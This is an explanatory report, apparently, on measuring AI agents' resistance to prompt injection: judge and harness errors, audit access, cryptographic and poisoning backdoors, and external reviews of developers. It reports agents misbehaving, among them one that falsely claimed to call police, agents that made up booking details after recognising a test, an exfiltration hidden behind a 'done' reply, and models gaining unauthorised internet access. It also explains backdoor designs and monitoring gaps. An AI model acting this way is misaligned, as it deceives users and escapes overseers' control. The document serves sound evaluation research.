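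The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how success is defined. *SIR* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, reports that its attack achieved the attacker's goal in 30 of 50 cases on Claude Opus 4.6. In 27 of those cases, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user was less likely to notice anything wrong. The ASR is 60% if only the attacker's goal counts and 54% if the agent must also finish the user's task.

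The mix of scenarios also differs. AgentDojo's workspace domain grew from 240 of 629 cases to 560 of 949. If an agent had an ASR of 10% in that domain and 50% in the others, its overall ASR would fall from about 35% on the old collection to 26% on the new one, even though the agent had not changed. The seller may also have changed the model between the two tests.

Two tests can use the same models and scenarios and still produce different results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea of whether agents leak private data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own software and ran the same three models on the same 12 scenarios. On the six scenarios that Singapore designed, one model completed 58.3% of runs correctly and safely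 in Singapore's software, but only 35.0% in Korea's. On the six Korean scenarios, the institutes disagreed about which model did the work most accurately. The institutes had simulated the user differently, set different limits on run length and connected some of the tools differently.

### Errors by judges

A tester who cannot check the final state of an account usually needs a person or another model to judge whether an attack worked. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

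measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. The first system appears less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two. Testers should therefore measure a judge's errors separately for each system.

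False successes distort results most when real successes are rare. Hofer and colleagues compared the verdicts of the judge model that guided TAP's search with AgentDojo's state checks. On GPT-5, the judge's verdicts matched the checks 85.9% of the time and missed no real success, but only 29.4% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked. These figures imply an ASR of about 20% using the judge's verdicts, compared with about 6% using the state checks. Part of the gap was deliberate, because the researchers had told the judge to reward partial progress. Their published success rates came from the state checks, so the judge's errors did not inflate them.

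A crude judge can make a nearly useless attack look like the best one in a study. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the models' answers back into English. When they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases and ranked first of eight. When a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing, the success rate was 2.7% and the attack ranked last. Vicuna had translated the request instead of answering it in 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed by hand.

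Repeating an attack raises the chance that the judge wrongly records a success, as well as the chance that the attack works. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 harmless answers. The tester should confirm apparent successes by another method, especially when the result depends on the best of many attempts.

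### Errors in the test software

Shaw audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and found four faults in its harness, none of which produced an obviously wrong number.

The most basic fault was that most attacks never reached the agent. The harness recognised only four exact descriptions of where to put the malicious text. If a scenario described the place in any other words, the harness left the text out without giving an error. It did this for 39 of the 43 attacks but still counted all 43 as attempts.

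The harness also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what it did with the tool. An email assistant that sent the user's own message would fail this test if the attacker also wanted it to send an email. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs in two ways. Checking only the tool's name gave an ASR of 21.7%, while checking the details of the call gave 1.2%.

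The harness had two more faults. When a task failed because a file was missing, the harness counted the failure as the defence blocking legitimate work. It also saved only the final percentages, so nobody could have discovered the other faults from the results.

The old harness reported an ASR of 62.8% for Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model. In Shaw's corrected version, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the agent opened the malicious content in 41 of them. The scoring error may not explain the whole drop, because the old harness mostly repeated one crude attack and the new one delivered 43 subtler ones. The model might still follow the crude attack. Shaw therefore concludes only that a valid test did not reproduce the reported weakness, not that the model is safe.

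Agent Security Bench, another collection of tests, has the same kind of scoring error. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success, even when the tool does something harmless. They attribute the 16.3% attack success rate that their filter still had on this benchmark to that rule.

A successful attack is strong evidence only after the tester has checked that the harm happened. Someone testing a closed product can check the mailbox or bank account, and should not rely on the agent's reply. In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra, the one successful attack sent out private data, but the agent told the user only that the requested work was done.

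### Failures that are not resistance

An agent that cannot complete the user's tasks often cannot complete the attacker's either. Shaw gave four models ten trivial tasks that each needed a tool. Three models completed all ten, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B never produced a valid tool call. An injection could hardly make that model send an email, so Shaw calls its security unmeasurable.

An attack sent through a commercial agent can fail because the agent makes a mistake in carrying out the request. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested 44 attacks on web services sent through three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build. Depending on the agent, 38 to 40 of them still worked. The differences between agents came from such mistakes, not from more selective refusal of malicious requests. Similar mistakes also spoiled legitimate tasks.

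An agent can look safe by claiming actions it never took. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes an agent that said it had called the police about a fraudster when it had not used any tool. The fraud failed, so the attack success rate was zero, but the agent had done nothing to protect the user.

An attack that fails because the agent hesitates is harder to classify. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking the user for more details, which stopped the attack because nobody was there to reply. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its usual instructions, often because it put off financial actions that lacked details. To test their defence without this hesitation, the researchers told the agent that it had enough information and should not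 ask questions. Asking the user protects her if she reads the question carefully, but much less if she approves requests by habit or has told the agent to work alone.

A defence can also lower the ASR by making the agent refuse too much. Wang and colleagues found that four of the five benchmarks they examined relied mainly on yes-or-no checks. Such checks cannot distinguish an agent that refuses too much from one that can tell which instructions are bad.

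It helps to sort results into more categories than success and failure. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) uses four outcomes: the model refuses, it passes on part of the malicious content, the agent's software stops the attack, or the attack gets through. Separating the first three usually requires a record of the run, which an outsider may not have. Baek and colleagues use a simpler method, marking a safety check as not applicable if the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked anything. For one model on the Korean scenarios, 2.5% of checks were not applicable in Singapore's software and 19.1% in Korea's.

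A black-box tester can run some controls without seeing inside the agent. The tester could openly ask the email assistant to forward a harmless letter, to see whether it can. The tester could also send a harmless email in the same format as the attack, to see whether the assistant normally opens such messages. If both controls work and the attack still fails, incompetence is a less likely explanation. The tester still would not know whether the model ignored the attack's instructions or a filter removed them.

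### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Baek and colleagues looked for agents that explicitly said they were being tested. They found this rarely, and only in a scenario that involved booking a flight on a website. In one run, the site would not open. The agent reasoned that it was in a test environment, made up reservation details and added the flights to the user's calendar. In another, after its card was rejected, the agent took the site for a demonstration and looked for a button to make a test payment.

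If an agent suspects that it is being tested, the measured ASR can be wrong in either direction. The agent might be more careful, which would make the ASR too low, or it might do something harmful because it believes that the money and the letters are not real, which would make the ASR too high. A success in an obviously artificial test is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than a success on a normal account.

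The two institutes hid file paths and web addresses that would have revealed the simulation to the agents. They could also read what the agents wrote while working. An outsider testing a closed product may see none of this text, and an agent could recognise a test without writing anything about it. The most practical precaution is to use an ordinary account with believable contents and check whether the agent behaves differently when the tester removes obvious signs of a test.

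### What a black-box result supports

The following claims about the email assistant are ordered from best supported to least supported, and each depends on more assumptions than the one before it.

1. **This version of the assistant forwarded the letter after reading this email.** One success is enough, provided that the tester confirms that the letter arrived and records the date and settings.
2. **An attacker with the same means could do it too.** This also requires that the tester had no access or information that the attacker would lack. The claim lasts until the seller changes the product.
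3. **Attacks of this kind succeed at about this rate.** The tester needs a sample that represents those attacks and the users' requests, a reliable way to judge success, and a clear statement of whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios.
4. **Attacks of this kind succeed less than 1% of the time.** About 300 independent failures support this, if the attacks reached the assistant and it was capable of carrying them out.
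5. **The new version resists these attacks better than the old one.** Both versions need the same scenarios, judge and number of attempts, and enough cases to detect a difference. Shaw calculates that even a fall in ASR from 60% to 35% takes 62 attack scenarios per version to detect reliably.
6. **The assistant resists outsiders in general.** Failures by many skilled attackers who adapted to the assistant make this more plausible, but no number of failures gives an upper bound for attacks that nobody has tried.

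## What access to the inside adds

A black-box tester often cannot tell why an attack failed. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need to see inside AI systems to answer questions like this. Much of their evidence came from image classifiers and chatbots, and not all of their premises apply equally well to agents.

### The case against relying on queries

Nobody can try every possible input, so black-box testers have to guess which ones are worth trying, and they tend to miss rare failures. This problem is probably worse with agents than with chatbots. A chatbot's inputs are mostly user messages, while an agent also reads emails, web pages and error messages over what may be hundreds of steps.

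Queries also test the whole product at once. For example, Casper and colleagues note that a black-box auditor cannot study input and output filters separately from the model. This also applies to agents, which have more parts than chatbots. But logs can show which part failed without access to the model's weights, as they did for Ji and colleagues.

Black-box results can mislead too, because they depend on what the auditor chooses to ask. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that models may do this more consistently than researchers believe.

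Developers can check whether a test reflects a model's ordinary behavior by comparing test results with records of ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. An outsider with only the test results could not have found either of these things.

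Casper and colleagues also argue that querying a model reveals little about why it behaves as it does. A language model's account of its own decision often doesn't match what caused it, so a tester cannot rely on the email assistant to explain why it forwarded the letter. A developer who sees a failure only from outside can also do little beyond training the model on that example. For agents, an execution trace solves part of this problem. If the trace shows that the harness allowed a payment without checking the recipient, the developer knows what to repair without looking inside the model.

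### What the weights add

The premise that white-box attacks are stronger fits agents least well. It rests mainly on evidence from image models. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that text is harder to optimise and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. In the later comparison by Hofer and colleagues, black-box search did better than gradient optimisation. With the methods tested so far, gradient attacks alone are a weak reason to ask a seller for an agent's weights.

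Gradient methods can find attack strings that look like nonsense and that a person would be very unlikely to try, whereas black-box methods usually produce readable text. A test that uses only readable attacks therefore provides little evidence about how an agent would respond to these strings. Casper and colleagues recommend combining the methods, for example by starting a gradient search from an attack that a person wrote.

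Fine-tuning lets a tester find out what the model could do if a little further training removed its refusals. It may also help when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. It adds less to a test of prompt injection, because the email assistant can already send mail and the tester only needs to know who can make it do so.

An auditor with the weights can also attack the model's activations directly, without looking for text that produces them. Gradients work well here because activations, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts. Resisting these attacks is stronger evidence of safety than resisting a list of malicious emails. A failed attack can be more informative than a successful one, because the successful one may not correspond to any email that a stranger could write.

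Activations can also help an auditor study what the model has inferred. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Examples of consistent answers are weak evidence that it doesn't. Showing that the model's activations contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence. For the email assistant, an auditor could similarly test whether the activations distinguish the user's sentences from the stranger's. Casper and colleagues caution that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

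### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Even access to the weights may not reveal some faults. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no efficient tester can find by queries alone. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company can get any application approved by slightly changing its details, such as the last digits of the amount.

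The construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer treats each input as a message m followed by an ending z. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored version is

h̃(m, z) = the trainer's chosen output, if z is a valid signature of m,

h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the trainer replaces z with a signature of m. On every other input, the two classifiers give the same answer, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

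Suppose only one in 2¹²⁸ possible endings is a valid signature for a given message. A tester who tried a billion random endings per second for 100 years would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding a valid one, so sending more queries does not solve the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights. Such a person might notice it but still could not produce a working trigger, even after seeing other people's triggered inputs.

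Their second result is stronger but covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. One of these networks has the form

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))).

Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is its inner product with the input x, and bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to x then shifts the argument of every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the decision.

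Even with the weights and the training data, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem to detect the pattern, and these problems are so hard that designers of quantum-resistant encryption rely on them. The trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm that the client specified, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. However, the trigger is easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

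### What the theorems imply for ordinary products

These theorems concern a dishonest trainer who plants a backdoor, and they do not show that any commercial agent has one. Prompt injection instead exploits weaknesses that nobody planted, which testers find regularly. The stranger who writes to the email assistant has no secret key. A dishonest seller who hosts the assistant would hardly need one, since the seller already controls the software that reads the mail. Backdoors matter more to an honest seller who builds on another company's model.

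The result about weights also does not cover large language models as developers train them, because the random first layer stays fixed in the simple networks, while developers of language models adjust weights throughout the network. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training, though they show that the signature-based kind can.

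Backdoors from poisoned data, the kind most research on language-model backdoors studies, are easier to reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples can install the trigger rule, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule the same way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

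The defender in Kaneko's proof needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and white-box access does not automatically supply them. Kaneko also proves only that the defender can reconstruct the rule, not that the defender can detect that a backdoor exists.

A buyer who needs assurance against a dishonest supplier therefore has to examine the training as well as the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one remedy, a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also does not easily cover cases where the buyer has hired the supplier to decide how to train the model.

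### Traces, prompts, filter settings and records

The other kinds of inside information cannot rule out a planted backdoor either, but they answer many everyday questions about agents without the weights.

A trace helps a tester improve an attack, as Zhang and colleagues showed, and interpret a failure. In the faulty benchmark that Shaw audited, a record of the agent's context would have shown that most of the attacks never reached the agent. The system prompt lets a tester check whether the agent broke the developer's instructions or followed badly written ones.

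Testers who know the details of a defence can check whether it depends on secrecy, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON. If they can also switch a filter off, they can measure how much of the agent's resistance comes from the filter and how much from the model.

Internal records cover events that no test of the finished product could reproduce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

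Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers, the company discovered transcripts that the search had missed. These contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

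Nobody could have discovered the January incident by querying a released model. But Anthropic had the records all along and still missed it, so access to records doesn't guarantee that someone will search the right ones.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. One part covers misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues in part that Anthropic's safeguards, including monitoring of its own agents, would probably prevent the worst outcomes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

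*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, drew on the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

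This access was modest. The reviewers based their assessment only on the internal report and did not run tests or inspect weights. Even so, a few withheld examples, which readers cannot judge for themselves, changed their view of one safeguard. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that they kept all their conclusions.

Public evidence can still matter to a reviewer with inside access. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

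These reviews concern catastrophic risks and do not measure whether a stranger's email can hijack an assistant. They matter for commercial agents because the seller's monitoring determines whether anyone notices an attack, and customers generally cannot see how well that monitoring works.

### Objections to inside access

Companies worry that evaluators could leak trade secrets or model weights. Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers and giving evaluators de facto white-box access through an interface. The interface needs careful design because some outputs, such as certain products of weights and activations, could let an evaluator reconstruct part of the model. In another version, evaluators develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs the finished tests on the real ones.

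Auditors could also work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater source of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's staff. But publishing details of a weak filter or monitor could help attackers, so some findings may have to stay secret at least until the company fixes the problem.

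On-site work and building a secure interface are both expensive, and a large developer can bear these costs more easily than a small company that sells an email assistant. If the small company uses a closed model from a supplier, it cannot provide the weights, but it can provide traces, its system prompt and its filter rules at much lower cost.

When the aim is to find weaknesses, inside information can make up for some of the time a tester lacks. A tester may have three weeks, while attackers have as long as the product is on sale. This makes a more basic objection, that tests should come from outside because real attacks do, less convincing for this kind of test. The tester can then send any successful email from an ordinary account to confirm that the attack works without inside access.

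### Current access arrangements

Most access to leading developers is voluntary, and the terms vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risks of agents these companies use internally. In a later progress report, METR (2026) said the depth of access and breadth of analysis let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

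Two further reviews gave evaluators more than a document to read. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one at OpenAI, for which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. The other, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

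| Review | What the evaluators could use | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff, on company devices that stayed on the premises | A broad public summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
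| Anthropic's research section, November 2026 | The internal report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on it |

Evaluators who have the right to disclose redactions can tell readers when evidence is missing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know that they cannot fully check those conclusions, but they could not have known this under the terms of the OpenAI pilot.

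In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. More access would not solve these problems. An evaluator who can see everything may still be unable to publish a finding or make the company act on it.

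Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to the models through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Google lobbied against this kind of access in 2021, according to Casper and colleagues, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify a system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

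The Commission's power applies to general-purpose models. It does not obviously extend to the harness and filters that a small company adds when it builds an email assistant on someone else's model, although many of an agent's weaknesses are in those parts.

### Matching the question to the access

Casper and colleagues propose that auditors should get more access when the stakes are higher. For an agent, it is more useful to choose access based on the question being audited, with auditors requesting the least they would need to answer it. The table applies this approach to the email assistant.

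| Question | Least access | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can this email make the current version forward the letter? | An ordinary account | Product descriptions do not show how the assistant behaves |
| Did the model disregard a failed email, or did a filter remove it? | A trace that includes the filter's decisions | The mailbox looks the same in both cases |
| Would the filter stop someone who knew its rules? | The rules and an ordinary account | A tester without the rules may miss ways around them |
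| Does a weakness come from the model or the harness? | The ability to replace or switch off parts | Replies and traces reflect both together |
| Do unreadable token strings work? | Token scores or weights | A search that sees only replies is unlikely to find them |
| Can the model still do what its training taught it to refuse? | Fine-tuning | A refusal does not show that the ability is missing |
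| How often does the assistant do harm in ordinary use? | Production records | Test requests may be unrepresentative, and the model may recognise them |
| Would the seller notice an attack? | Monitoring records and a staged attack | Customers cannot see the seller's alerts |
| Did a dishonest supplier plant a backdoor? | Verified training, including the random numbers | Queries cannot rule it out, and in some models neither can the weights |

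The access in the middle column makes an answer possible but doesn't guarantee one. Production records, for example, are useful only if someone can recognise the harmful cases among millions of ordinary ones. They also contain customers' private emails, so they may need stricter protection than the filter rules do.

The company that sells the assistant can arrange the access needed to answer the first four questions, even if the assistant runs on a closed model. It owns the harness and can swap in another supplier's model to see whether a weakness remains. It can use token scores and fine-tuning only if the model's supplier offers them. Only the supplier can show how it trained the model.
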